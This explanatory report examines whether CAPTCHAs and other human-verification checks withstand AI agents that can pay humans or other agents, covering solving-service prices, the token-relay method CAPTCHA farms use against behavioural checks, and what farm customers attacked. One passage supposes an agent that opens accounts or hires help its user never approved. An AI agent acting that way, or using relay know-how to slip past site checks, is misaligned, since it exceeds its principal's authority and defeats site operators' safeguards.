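# Can human-verification barriers hold when AI agents can hire humans or other agents?

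## What human-verification barriers test and how they are judged

A human-verification barrier is a check that an online service places before an action, such as opening an account, posting a comment or buying a ticket, to admit people and stop software. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as a distorted word or a grid of photographs. Services also send codes to mobile phones, ask for identity documents or have the visitor look into a camera. Without such checks, one party could pose as many users of a free service, because software can repeat an action thousands of times at almost no cost. In *The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (2026), Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other firms' websites, reported serving 7.6 billion challenges a day.

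An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a programming interface. An agent with money to spend may get past one of these checks by paying a person to pass it or by buying an account that has already passed. It may also get access from another agent. How much protection is left depends on what the check was meant to establish.

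### The CAPTCHA and its premise

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining CAPTCHA* that in 1997 the search engine AltaVista was already using the technique, putting distorted text in front of its page for submitting web addresses. A group around Luis von Ahn at Carnegie Mellon University coined the term in 2000 and published a formal treatment in 2003.

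*CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defines a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs cannot. One motivating case was a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote for their university, students at MIT responded with their own, and the two schools finished with about 21,000 votes each, while no other school reached 1,000. Another was free e-mail, where bots were signing up for thousands of accounts a minute.

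Nobody can prove that a program will never pass a test that people pass. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore did what cryptographers do and based security on a problem that experts agree is hard. They defined a CAPTCHA as a test that at least a share α of the human population passes with a probability above β, and for which any program that passes with a probability above η can be used to solve an AI problem that the research community considers hard. Either the test keeps programs out, or someone breaks it and AI research gains a useful result. They knew that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually, but argued that a CAPTCHA has to be hard only at the moment a visitor answers it, so a site can switch to a new problem when the old one is solved.

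The assumption that software cannot pass these tests has weakened, though unevenly. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes a study whose solver reached 85.4% accuracy across 16 classes of visual puzzle and usually learned an unfamiliar class after one or two encounters. A month earlier, Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relayed an account of one of Anthropic's strongest Claude models wavering over which shape was the odd one out until the challenge expired.

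The human half has a gap that better puzzles cannot close. The definition covers only what a program can do by itself, leaving out the people it might call on. A program that forwards the picture to a paid worker and returns the worker's answer passes without solving any AI problem. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues argue in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, a 2010 study of the solving trade, that such a relay sidesteps the point on which the whole design rests.

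Modern checks often show no puzzle. Rijo describes the usual arrangement, in which a script in the visitor's browser gathers signals, the browser receives a token (short-lived data showing that someone passed the check), and the website's server confirms the token with the company that runs the check. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 returns a score between 0 and 1, and most sites treat 0.5 as the line between software and a probable person. A token is evidence about the visitor who presents it only if it is bound, meaning tied to one person, device or session so that no one else can use it.

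### Four things a check may establish

"Proving you are human" can mean proving any of at least four different facts, and services often test for one when they need another.

The first is presence, meaning that a living person is taking part now. The *Glossary* of digital-identity terms from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the biometric version, liveness detection, as measuring anatomical features or reactions to determine whether a sample comes from a living subject present at the point of capture. A CAPTCHA is a simpler test, in which the site infers from a correct answer that a person is present.

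Distinctness is a separate test, needed when a service such as a poll or a free trial can accept any number of visitors as long as each is a different person. These services are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many users. A CAPTCHA protects against this only through the labour it demands, because one person can solve a thousand of them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that requiring a fresh phone number or e-mail address reduces duplicate accounts, but neither is scarce enough to show that its holder differs from every other user. It proposes a digital credential limited to one per person per issuer.

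A service may also want accountability, the ability to hold someone responsible afterwards. NIST divides this between identity proofing, which establishes that a claimed identity is real, and non-repudiation, which protects against a person falsely denying that they carried out a transaction. Accountability usually reduces privacy. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) says that access to the web can have only two of three properties, which are being decentralised, anonymous and accountable. Access is decentralised and anonymous by default, and a client that a site has blocked can come back under a new account with its reputation intact.

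The last is intent, which means that the person present is the one who wants the action done. NIST's nearest term, authentication intent, is narrower. It covers steps, such as pressing a button, that confirm that the owner of a login means to use it and that malware isn't secretly using it.

If an agent pays a stranger to pass the check, the presence requirement is met, because a real person reads the challenge and answers it. Distinctness holds for the first account but fails when the same stranger passes again for a second. Any name on record belongs to the stranger and not to the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The check no longer shows intent, because the stranger wants the fee and may have no idea what the account is for. Adding a button to press would not help, because the stranger will press it willingly. A site can notice the substitution only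 if it already knows whom to expect, which is true of a bank checking an existing customer but not of a site signing up a new user.

### Three kinds of visitor

Automated programs may visit websites for different reasons. Rijo cites Cloudflare's count that automated traffic made up 57.4% of requests for web pages on its network in the week to 5 June 2026. Site owners want or at least tolerate much of this traffic.

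Some visitors are agents that their users have authorised. Cloudflare gives the example of an assistant that books concert tickets, and sees no meaningful difference between it and the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand. A visit can also pass from a person to an agent partway through. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe a shopper who browses a store and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant. If the shopper passes a presence check at the start of that session, the result is out of date once the assistant takes over.

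Another is the bot that an abuser runs. Lee's *The age of agents* gives mass price scraping and the testing of stolen credit cards as examples. The abuser does want these actions done and has money to spend on them.

The remaining kind is an agent acting outside its instructions. While working on a task for its user, it opens an account or hires help that the user never approved and might have forbidden. Adler and colleagues worry about a related case, in which agents misrepresent whose goals they serve.

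A server cannot identify the party behind a request, so the same barrier applies to authorised agents, abusers and agents that have strayed from their users' instructions. An authorised agent can ask its user to pass the check, which takes a few seconds. An abuser will pay the market price to get past it if the result is worth more. An agent that has strayed can use only the money and accounts its user entrusted to it, and has no informed human to vouch for what it is doing. A check that is only a nuisance to a spammer could therefore, in principle, be a serious obstacle to such an agent. A check strict enough to stop the spammer will also turn away many legitimate assistants.

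### Cost per pass, and what a cap adds

Motoyama and colleagues proposed judging CAPTCHAs by their effect on an attacker's profit. Let p be the price of one attempt and a the acceptance rate, the share of attempts that succeed. If attempts are independent, a pass takes 1/a attempts on average and so costs p/a. The barrier deters a buyer when p/a is greater than v, the value of a pass to that buyer.

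*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to compare language models on ordinary tasks, then takes the lowest figure among all available models and a hired human expert. The same step applies to a barrier. If software can't solve a puzzle, the agent takes the next cheapest route, and the price of that route is the most it ever has to pay to get past the puzzle.

A service can partly control the value v. Motoyama and colleagues worked through the case of e-mail spam, using an earlier study's estimate that each message earned about $0.00001, though they warned that this figure came from a single study. At $1 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs, a new account paid for itself after about 100 messages. If the mail provider closes spamming accounts before then, even a trivial puzzle makes spamming unprofitable. The formula can also understate the attacker's costs, because a failure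 can cost more than p. Many forums at the time, for example, blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers.

Making a test harder hinders weak software far more than it hinders paid people. Von Ahn and colleagues showed how to make a test harder by repeating it, since a program that passes one time in ten will pass two fresh challenges in a row only one time in a hundred. If the second challenge appears only after a correct answer to the first, the average number of challenges attempted per pass rises by a factor of 1 + 1/a, where a is the chance of passing a single challenge. That factor is 11 for the program but only slightly more than 2 for a hired worker who is right 95% of the time (an assumed figure). Honest visitors also face about twice as many challenges, which takes more time and patience.

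If each person may pass at most k times, n passes need at least n/k different people, however cheap the puzzle is. If it takes a payment of w to persuade one person to give up their allowance, the cost per pass becomes p/a + w/k.

This example uses invented numbers. An abuser wants 10,000 accounts worth $0.50 each, or $5,000 in all. Each attempt at the service's puzzle costs $0.002 and succeeds 80% of the time. The service can switch to a harder puzzle, which triples the price of an attempt and lowers the success rate to 60%. Or it can keep the easy puzzle and limit each person to two accounts, which a person would give up for $3 in total.

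| Barrier (invented figures) | Cost per pass | Least number of people | Bill for 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | $0.0025 | 1 | $25 |
| Harder puzzle | $0.01 | 1 | $100 |
| Easy puzzle, two accounts per person | $1.5025 | 5,000 | $15,025 |

The harder puzzle quadruples the buyer's cost, but that is still only a fiftieth of what the accounts are worth. To deter this buyer through difficulty alone, the service would have to make a pass 200 times as expensive as it was with the easy puzzle. The cap deters the buyer immediately because they are no longer paying for labour time. One worker can solve all the puzzles of either kind, taking about 52 hours for the easy version at 15 seconds an attempt, but under the cap the buyer must find and persuade 5,000 people.

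The result depends heavily on w, because the scheme becomes profitable again if people will give up their two accounts for less than about $1. It also assumes that the service can recognise a returning person, which is the distinctness problem described earlier. If the service counts something else, such as accounts or payment cards, the cap applies to those rather than to people.

Ticket sales show the difference between a limit per account and a limit per person. The seller Ticketmaster checks for verifiable accounts, unique payment cards and unique internet addresses, and sometimes sends a code to the buyer's phone. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, one group of brokers got round these checks with thousands of accounts, some fictitious and some bought from other people. The agency alleges that the group bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts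 for a Taylor Swift concert in March 2023 with a limit of six tickets. The cap forced the brokers to hold about as many accounts as the formula's minimum of 46, but it did not require a comparable number of people. For a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, the group allegedly bought 1,530 tickets through 277 accounts, or more than five per account, so some accounts seem to have exceeded the cap.

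### What it means for a barrier to hold

In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues judged the CAPTCHA on three questions. They concluded that it told computers and humans apart and that it did not prevent large-scale automated access, but that it did limit such access to attackers whose business could absorb the cost. The first conclusion is much less true today. It is still right to judge such questions separately, because "hold" can mean at least five things.

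A barrier can hold in five senses. It may stop a visitor completely, so that no payment gets it through. It may only slow the visitor down, which matters a lot when tickets sell out in minutes but little when a spammer is stockpiling accounts. It may make passing expensive, as measured by comparing p/a with v. It may limit the number of passes by requiring n/k different people. It may also leave a trace that leads to someone responsible. The same check can succeed in one sense and fail in others. For example, a CAPTCHA on an obscure blog may cost more to pass than a spam comment earns there, yet stop nobody who is willing to pay. A claim that a barrier holds is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the check, the kind of visitor and the sense of "holds".

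The trace can be useful even after everything else has failed. The FTC filed its complaint in August 2025, almost two and a half years after the Swift concert. The brokers argued that the law behind the case, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, did not apply to them because they used no bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The judge held that the statute applies to "any person" who circumvents a ticket seller's security measures, and that people working in concert can do the same harm as software. The FTC's allegations have not yet been proved.

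## What it costs to have people solve CAPTCHAs

Whether a CAPTCHA deters a buyer depends on p, the price of one attempt. Businesses that sell CAPTCHA solutions, called solving services, publicly advertise this price per thousand. In a 2010 study, Motoyama and colleagues made the first detailed measurements of this trade.

### Buying solutions and working as solvers

From September 2009 to February 2010, the researchers paid eight services to solve CAPTCHAs. Every five minutes they sent the same image to all eight and recorded the answers and delays, but they never used the answers on a website. The images came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, which supplied puzzles to many other sites. Lacking an answer key, the researchers treated the most common answer among the services as correct. When they checked about a thousand images by eye, this method failed on roughly 8% of them, so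 the accuracy figures are approximate.

They also signed up as workers at Kolotibablo and PixProfit, two job sites that supplied the labour for the services Antigate and DeCaptcher. They did not want to solve puzzles for spammers themselves, so they paid the same service to solve each image and submitted the answer it returned. They also interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E. His claims about speed, accuracy and labour matched their measurements of his business.

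| Service | List price per 1,000 | Median error rate | Median response time | Measured capacity per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate | $1.00 | 12.4% | 9.6 s | 27–41 |
| CaptchaBot | $1.00 | 13.3% | 12.8 s | 14–15 |
| DeCaptcher | $2.00 | 10.3% | 17.1 s | 14–15 |
| CaptchaBypass | $5.00 | 13.4% | 15.9 s | – |
| BeatCaptchas | $6.00 | 10.3% | 17.3 s | 8 |
| BypassCaptcha | $6.50 | 19.9% | 14.1 s | 4 |
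| CaptchaGateway | $6.60 | 11.9% | 21.3 s | – |
| ImageToText | $20.00 | 11.3% | 9.4 s | – |

Higher prices did not reliably mean better service. ImageToText charged twenty times as much as Antigate but was only 0.2 seconds faster. Some expensive services relied on deals with makers of spamming software, who steered their users to one service and took a share of the revenue. When an independent programmer connected one such program to DeCaptcher instead, the cost of a solution fell by more than 90%. CaptchaBypass and CaptchaGateway closed during the study, and the researchers suspected that cheaper competitors had driven them out of business.

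At Antigate's list price, p is $0.001 and the acceptance rate a is about 0.88, so each pass costs $0.00114. The true cost was probably closer to $0.001, because customers did not have to pay for wrong answers. The cost could rise during busy hours. Antigate turned away so many requests at $1 per thousand that the researchers offered $2, though it usually charged them less than that. One afternoon DeCaptcher solved 8 images a second when offered $2 per thousand and, a few minutes later, 18 a second when offered $5.

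Capacity was not much of a constraint either. Antigate must have had at least 400 to 500 people working at once to keep up with the test, and the researchers ran out of budget before they found its limit. They estimated the whole industry's capacity at around a million CAPTCHAs a day, which looks low because Antigate's measured rate alone would exceed two million a day if its workers could sustain it around the clock.

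Half of all answers arrived within 14 seconds and three-quarters within 20, fast enough for most websites. Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the study, explained in a reader discussion at the security news site Krebs on Security (2012) that a tighter time limit would not help. If honest visitors take 15 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a site has to allow about 30 seconds to avoid shutting many of them out. Sending the puzzle from California to China and back adds about a fifth of a second, far less than the normal variation between honest visitors.

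Unfamiliar puzzles did give the workers trouble. The median error rate was 5% on PayPal's CAPTCHA but 57% on that of Youku, a Chinese video site. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced Asirra on one of its sites. Asirra asks the visitor to pick out the cats among 12 photographs of cats and dogs. DeCaptcher took five weeks to support it and charged $4 per thousand, double its usual price. The service got 46.5% of the researchers' test images right, with a median time of 39 seconds.

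### Who does the work and what they earn

To find out where the workers lived, the researchers made CAPTCHAs that spelled out three digits as words in one of 21 languages, with instructions in the same language. A worker who could read the words only had to type the digits, while a guess had about a 1 in 500 chance of being right. On average, the services got 39% right in English and 35% in simplified Chinese. Antigate got 24% right in Russian. ImageToText solved CAPTCHAs in languages that no other service could handle, including two in Klingon, an invented language the researchers had included as a control.

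A second set of images carried instructions to enter the current time. Of the 1,583 usable replies, 78% matched the time zone that covers China, 6% matched India's and 3% matched Eastern Europe's. The labour has since moved, and F5's *Turing in His Grave* reports that by May 2020 nearly three-quarters of the known workers at the service Anti-Captcha were in Venezuela, Indonesia or Vietnam.

Wages fell quickly in the trade's first years. On the earliest offer that Motoyama and colleagues could trace, from September 2006, workers bid about one cent per CAPTCHA, or $10 per thousand. Advertisements still offered as much as $10 in 2007, but a typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, when some workers earned only $0.50. By then, customers commonly paid $2 per thousand and sometimes $1. The work needs no skill beyond reading and typing, so recruitment shifted from Eastern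 Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Services that paid workers more lost customers to those that paid less. One job site told its workers in December 2009 that its prices were too high to attract enough CAPTCHAs, and soon cut their pay from $1 to $0.75 per thousand.

Motoyama (2011), in *Understanding the Role of Outsourced Labor in Web Service Abuse*, found the same decline on Freelancer.com, a site where people advertise odd jobs. Median offers for CAPTCHA work fell to about $1 per thousand as the number of advertisements grew. The postings span seven years, but the evidence is limited because a program could extract a price from only about a tenth of them.

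At these rates, even the most productive workers earned little. Kolotibablo published the earnings of its top 100 solvers, who averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009. A month later, after the site changed its bonuses, the average had fallen to $47. In 2012, the site offered $0.35 to $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Krebs on Security calculated that someone who solved six a minute for eight hours without a break would earn $1 to $2.88.

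In 2021, a researcher at the security company F5 joined the service 2Captcha as both worker and customer to write *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver*. The researcher earned two-thirds of a cent for solving 22 text puzzles. 2Captcha paid workers $0.30 per thousand text puzzles and charged customers $0.75. For reCAPTCHA, it paid $1.01 per thousand and charged $2.99. Workers therefore received between a third and two-fifths of what customers paid. In March 2026, 2Captcha replied to a complaint on the software-review site SourceForge about earning one cent an hour, saying the work was meant as pocket money, not a full-time job.

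Solving services charge more than they pay workers, so they could cut prices without cutting wages. Mr. E said in 2010 that half of his revenue was profit and 10% went to servers, which left 40% for workers and the software makers who brought him customers.

### Why people displaced software

Software had not displaced human CAPTCHA solvers, even though a program can solve CAPTCHAs at almost no cost once someone has written it. Motoyama and colleagues tested two programs to find out why. Xrumer, a $540 tool for posting spam on forums, solved most of the weak CAPTCHAs it supported in a second or less without a mistake. But after its October 2008 version broke the standard CAPTCHAs of several forum packages, the makers of two of the biggest packages changed their CAPTCHAs. Xrumer's author responded in 2009 by connecting the program to two human CAPTCHA-solving services.

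The other program, reCaptchaOCR, was a proof of concept for solving the stronger reCAPTCHA. It correctly read 30% of reCAPTCHA images from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people correctly read 75–90%. reCAPTCHA changed its images again within six weeks of the first public report about the program.

The researchers then asked how much use a new program would have to get before it paid for itself. Suppose it costs $10,000 to develop and is right 30% of the time, while workers charge $0.50 per thousand, or $0.0005 each. For the same money the workers would deliver

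$10,000 / $0.0005 = 20 million solutions.

To produce 20 million right answers, the program has to make

20 million / 0.3 ≈ 67 million attempts,

which is the "over 65 million" in the paper. Both the development cost and the accuracy were assumptions, though plausible ones. A programmer had offered the researchers a reCAPTCHA solver for $6,500, and at that price the break-even point would still be 43 million attempts.

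The 20 million figure matters because a program may stop working when the CAPTCHA changes. Microsoft's CAPTCHA was the most common type at both job sites, at 26% and 43% of the images. If the whole industry solved a million CAPTCHAs a day in the same proportions, a program that solved every Microsoft CAPTCHA would need roughly seven to eleven weeks to reach 20 million solutions. That is longer than reCAPTCHA took to change its images, and a single service would need even longer because none handled the industry's whole volume. The calculation also leaves out the cost of computing. At the 12 seconds per image that reCaptchaOCR needed on its faster setting, 67 million attempts would have kept one laptop of the time busy for about 25 years.

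A low success rate also makes software easier to detect, because a site that sees the share of correct answers drop suddenly can infer that a program is at work and switch puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues pointed out that this reverses the usual roles in computer security, since the site invents new puzzles and the attacker has the harder job of recognising them, as defenders normally do with new viruses. Mr. E had tried software and called it "a big waste of time". The researchers concluded that people had taken over the commercial market, leaving software with the puzzles that sites rarely changed, though they added that a technical breakthrough could reverse this.

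### Prices since 2010

*How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found signs of that reversal. It compared five services. Four advertised human labour, and the fifth, CapSolver, claimed to use only software. The researchers took prices from the services' own websites but tested quality themselves, submitting each kind of CAPTCHA to each service every five minutes for a day. Success rates reached about 90% in most cases, and image puzzles normally took 20 to 40 seconds. CapSolver succeeded more than 80% of the time on most types and was usually the fastest, which convinced the researchers that it did use only software.

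Most of these tests ran on demonstration pages hosted by 2Captcha, one of the five services, and success could be lower on a busy site with other defences. The one test on a live sign-up page was on Microsoft's Outlook, which used FunCaptcha, a puzzle that requires spatial reasoning. 2Captcha, DeathByCaptcha and CapSolver reported every attempt in that test as unsolvable.

CapSolver charged $0.80 per thousand for the picture-based reCAPTCHA v2. By 2Captcha's own statistics, it paid its workers $1 per thousand image puzzles, so a human service paying that wage could not have matched CapSolver's price. The break-even point for software had also shifted. If labour costs $1 per thousand and the software is right 80% of the time, a $10,000 program pays for itself after 12.5 million attempts. Websites had also largely stopped designing their own CAPTCHAs and bought them from a few suppliers, so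 one program could serve customers attacking many different sites.

The later figures are mostly advertised prices. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) quotes a stable $1 to $4 per thousand, citing the services' own web pages, accessed in April 2025. 2Captcha listed the prices below in September 2025, and xpay's *CapSolver Pricing* (2026) recorded CapSolver's prices in May 2026.

| Year | Customer pays per 1,000 | Worker gets per 1,000 | Basis |
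|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1–20, text | $0.50–1 | Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions and joined as workers |
| 2012 | $0.70–1, text | $0.35–1 | Advertised by Antigate and Kolotibablo |
| 2021 | $0.75, text; $2.99, reCAPTCHA | $0.30; $1.01 | Advertised by 2Captcha; F5 tried the work |
| 2023 | $0.40–1.39, text; $0.80–2.99, reCAPTCHA v2 | $0.26, text; $1, images | Advertised; Jin and colleagues tested speed and success |
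| 2025 | $0.50–1, text; $1–2.99, reCAPTCHA v2 | – | Advertised by 2Captcha |
| 2026 | $0.40, text; $0.80, reCAPTCHA v2 | – | Advertised by CapSolver, which claims to use only software |

Other sellers' prices are in or near the same range. YesCaptcha's *Princing Table* lists reCAPTCHA v2 at 15 to 20 yuan per thousand, or between $2 and $3. hCaptcha, which has tracked prices since 2016, reports in *How much is Google’s bot detection really worth?* that the average for reCAPTCHA is below $1 and has not risen materially. hCaptcha competes with reCAPTCHA and has an interest in that conclusion. It also claims on that page that no major solving service supports its own puzzles, but all five services in the 2023 comparison sold solutions to them for between $0.60 and $2.99 per thousand.

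Solving a text puzzle has cost about a tenth of a cent or less since 2010, before adjusting for inflation. Solving reCAPTCHA v2 costs up to three times as much. Some prices have risen. Between 2023 and 2026, CapSolver raised its price for GeeTest's sliding and clicking puzzles from $0.60 to $1.20 per thousand.

It has become harder to tell whether the price of a solved CAPTCHA pays for human work or software. *Broken Gates* (2026) describes services that combine the two, and customers who take the cheapest route. General-purpose AI models need no solver development. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models from that year and reported only that the expected cost was less than 10 cents per success on the easier puzzles. That bound is too loose to show whether the models cost less than a human service.

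### What a tenth of a cent stops

Motoyama and colleagues saw a CAPTCHA as, in effect, a small tax on abuse. In 2011 Motoyama posted job advertisements on Freelancer.com and collected bids for several kinds of abuse. The table tests that view by comparing those bids with the price of solving one CAPTCHA, at $1 per thousand.

| Item for sale in 2011 | Price each | One CAPTCHA as a share of the price |
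|---|---|---|
| Bulk e-mail, sent | $0.00075 | 133% |
| Hotmail account | $0.007 | 14% |
| Twitter follower | $0.02 | 5% |
| Gmail account | $0.07 | 1.4% |
| Link from a blog | $0.30 | 0.3% |

The e-mail is the only item that costs less than solving a CAPTCHA. If a mail provider required a new CAPTCHA for every message, sending bulk mail at this price would lose money. But providers put the CAPTCHA on the sign-up page, which spreads its cost over all of an account's messages. Requiring one for every message would stop the spam, but honest users would also have to solve a CAPTCHA each time they sent an e-mail.

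The cost of solving CAPTCHAs deters attackers more when most attempts fail for other reasons. In credential stuffing, an attacker tries passwords stolen from one site on another, hoping some customers reused them. F5's *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA* describes attackers who buy one solution for each login attempt. If one password in a thousand works (an assumed rate), each captured account costs $1 in CAPTCHAs at $1 per thousand solutions, or $3 at 2Captcha's highest reCAPTCHA v2 price. That is too much for an account worth a few cents, but not for a bank login. Scraping a million pages, with a CAPTCHA on each, would cost $1,000 at the lower price, which a competitor may pay for price data but a hobbyist probably won't.

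The cost of solving a CAPTCHA hardly matters when a single pass is valuable. The Carnegie Mellon students who cast about 21,000 votes in the 1999 poll could have bought a CAPTCHA solution for every vote for about $21 in total at the 2010 price. For a ticket reseller who expects to make $50 on a seat, a tenth of a cent is negligible, but waiting 20 to 40 seconds for the solution could mean losing the seat.

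Mr. E's customer list also fits the idea of a tax. He had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75% of his traffic. We would expect this if the cost favours large, efficient operations, though many wholesale businesses have a few dominant customers for other reasons.

A site can try to make its CAPTCHAs more expensive to solve, with mixed results. Jin and colleagues compared hCaptcha's difficulty settings and found that harder puzzles made little difference to the solving services' speed or success. Puzzles from Arkose Labs, the maker of FunCaptcha, seem to do better. 2Captcha's 2025 list prices them at $1.45 to $50 per thousand and showed spare capacity for only 578 a minute, compared with more than 11,000 for reCAPTCHA v2. At the top price, a pass costs five cents, or about 70% of what a Gmail account sold for in 2011. The site also has to pay for the checks, including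 those on honest visitors. According to hCaptcha, Google charges large customers at least $1 per thousand, which is about what a solving service charges to defeat them.

In 2012, Savage advised using the CAPTCHA as a filter. It removes the abusers whose businesses are least profitable, so the site can reserve costlier checks, such as a code sent to a phone, for the few cases that look suspicious. Google was already doing this in 2010, asking for a phone code only after a visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and done something unusual, such as opening several accounts from one internet address.

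This arrangement depends on volume, so it is weak against an AI agent that wants only one account. Passing once might never trigger the costlier check, and the smallest package most services sold in 2010 was 1,000 solutions, for as little as $1. Getting an account with a solving service could be harder than paying for it. Antigate and CaptchaBot admitted new customers only with an invitation code, and Antigate also made visitors type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic letters.

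## How CAPTCHA farms work against behavioural checks

A CAPTCHA farm is a service that passes challenges to paid human workers. When the challenges were pictures of distorted text, the farm only had to send a worker the picture and return the typed answer to the customer. Most large sites now use behavioural checks, which judge visitors partly by how they move and click. *C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 survey in which 88% of the CAPTCHAs on top websites were of this kind. Farms sell passes for these checks too, at $1 to $4 per thousand, though it might seem impossible for one person to pass such a check on another's behalf.

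### How a behavioural check works

Nguyen and colleagues studied the developer documentation of six services: reCAPTCHA v2 and v3, hCaptcha, Arkose Labs, GeeTest and Cloudflare's Turnstile. The companies market them very differently, but all six follow the same sequence. On a site that sells concert tickets, it would run like this:

1. The site's developers register with the CAPTCHA provider and receive two keys. The public site key tells the provider which site a request concerns, and the secret key stays on the site's server.
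2. A visitor opens the sales page. The browser loads the provider's script, which starts recording behaviour such as mouse movements.
3. The script contacts the provider and quotes the site key. The provider may send back a puzzle, though reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile do without one.
4. When the visitor solves the puzzle or submits the form, the script sends the provider a summary of the visitor's behaviour, along with any answer.
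5. The provider estimates how likely it is that the visitor is a bot, and sends the browser a token that stands for this result.
6. The browser submits the token to the site together with the ticket order.
7. The site's server sends the token and the secret key to the provider, which replies with a pass, a fail or a score. The site then decides whether to accept the order.

Jin and colleagues observe that many providers keep puzzles that software can already solve, because they can collect behavioural data while someone works on them. The puzzle itself may therefore matter less than it appears to.

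The browser carries a token rather than the score itself, so a visitor can't tamper with the verdict. Tokens also expire quickly, which prevents an abuser from stockpiling them. According to Google's *Verifying the user's response*, a reCAPTCHA token lasts two minutes and can be used only once. Cloudflare's Turnstile tokens last five minutes and are also intended for a single use.

Neither rule ties the token to the visitor who passed the challenge. When a site's server asks either company to confirm a token, it can include the visitor's IP address but doesn't have to. Google's reply gives the time of the challenge and the name of the site, but no details about the browser that passed. Some providers, including Arkose Labs, share such details with their client sites.

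### Why relay still works

Relay means passing a check by having someone else complete it and send back the result. Some older CAPTCHAs already bound each puzzle to the browser that received it. *A Study of CAPTCHAs for Securing Web Services* (2011) describes how the server stored an identifier for the browser with the correct answer, so that only that browser could submit the solution. This did not prevent relay, because the attacker's program received the puzzle and submitted the answer itself, and the worker who solved it never had any contact with the site.

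A behavioural check is harder to copy because the puzzle can change as the visitor responds. For example, reCAPTCHA may replace one photograph with another after a click. Farms have adapted by connecting the worker directly to the provider. The customer sends the farm the target page's address and site key. The farm passes these to software on the worker's computer, which loads the check as though the worker had opened that page. The provider sends any puzzle straight to the worker, observes the worker's behaviour and issues a token. The farm passes the token to the customer, whose program submits it with its own form. When the site's server checks the token with the provider, the provider confirms it.

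Better analysis of behaviour doesn't stop CAPTCHA farms, because the CAPTCHA provider is observing a real person. The token is evidence that someone passed, but the site treats it as evidence about the visitor who submitted the form.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that the worker never needs to visit the target site. They set up a test page with a CAPTCHA and ordered solutions from several farms. The farms returned valid tokens, but the page recorded no visits from them. Not having to visit the site also lets farms sell tokens for pages that only a logged-in customer can reach.

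Some proposed defences assumed that a farm would still have to copy the puzzle. For *Three-Way Dissection of a Game-CAPTCHA* (2013), Mohamed, Sachdeva and colleagues built short games in which the visitor drags moving objects to their targets, such as a bone to a dog. They expected a snapshot to be out of date by the time a worker responded. To test this, they had 20 people play from snapshots on the same computer as the game, which eliminated network delay. These players ran out of time in 9% to 40% of attempts, depending on the game, while 40 people who played normally finished every time. Nguyen and colleagues object that farms don't relay puzzles this way. The provider would send the game directly to the worker, who could play it as easily as an honest visitor.

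The newer method leaves a clue that the older one did not. The check runs on the worker's computer but the customer's computer submits the form, so a site or provider that compared the two might notice a mismatch. But the worker and the customer are cooperating, and all six farms that Nguyen and colleagues studied offered ways to make the two computers look alike. The researchers concluded that this makes farms difficult to combat.

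### What two farms' customers were attacking

The farm has to tell the worker's software which page a pass is for, so anyone who signs up as a worker can record the targets. Nguyen and colleagues did this with three accounts at 2Captcha and one at another farm, 9kw. Motoyama and colleagues had bought the answers they submitted as workers, but Nguyen and colleagues did not want to complete attacks or put money into the trade, so their system altered the site key in each task. The CAPTCHA provider then returned an error, and the farm moved on to the next task. They feared that so many failures would get the accounts banned, but none were.

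They collected data between 6 March and 6 August 2023, with a gap of about two months after a security incident took down their university's network. In 92 days of recording, the four accounts received 425,257 requests for passes on 1,417 sites. About 255,480 of these, or 60%, were for Twitter.

To learn what customers wanted, three researchers examined the 361 organisations that received at least five requests, which covered 98.6% of the data. They visited the pages, looked for software for attacking them and searched for news about bots on them. They arrived at 34 categories in four groups. To test the scheme, they independently classified a final tenth of the organisations, and their labels agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Classification and testing took more than 200 hours in total.

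| Group | Requests | Categories, with requests in each |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | 327,242 | Social media accounts 276,809; gaming accounts 30,153; dating sites 10,395; e-mail accounts 9,533; hosting accounts 341; comment spam 11 |
| Abuse | 66,549 | Pirated downloads 24,652; free trials and other offers 11,345; travel sites 9,668; cryptocurrency 7,197; Amazon delivery shifts 6,739; content theft 2,923; link shorteners 2,185; votes 581; collectibles 428; fashion releases 312; online marketplaces 215; appointments 197; flight tickets 107 |
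| Grey or benign | 9,892 | Government data 7,064; developers' tests 1,798; shopping data 368; people searches 321; articles 164; search and advertising 84; company data 69; removal of personal data 19; reports of piracy 5 |
| Fraud | 8,084 | Inflated streaming figures 5,272; event tickets 1,632; identity fraud 845; gift and payment cards 307; lawsuit settlements 21; surveys 7 |

The researchers could not establish the purpose of most of the remaining 7,900 or so requests.

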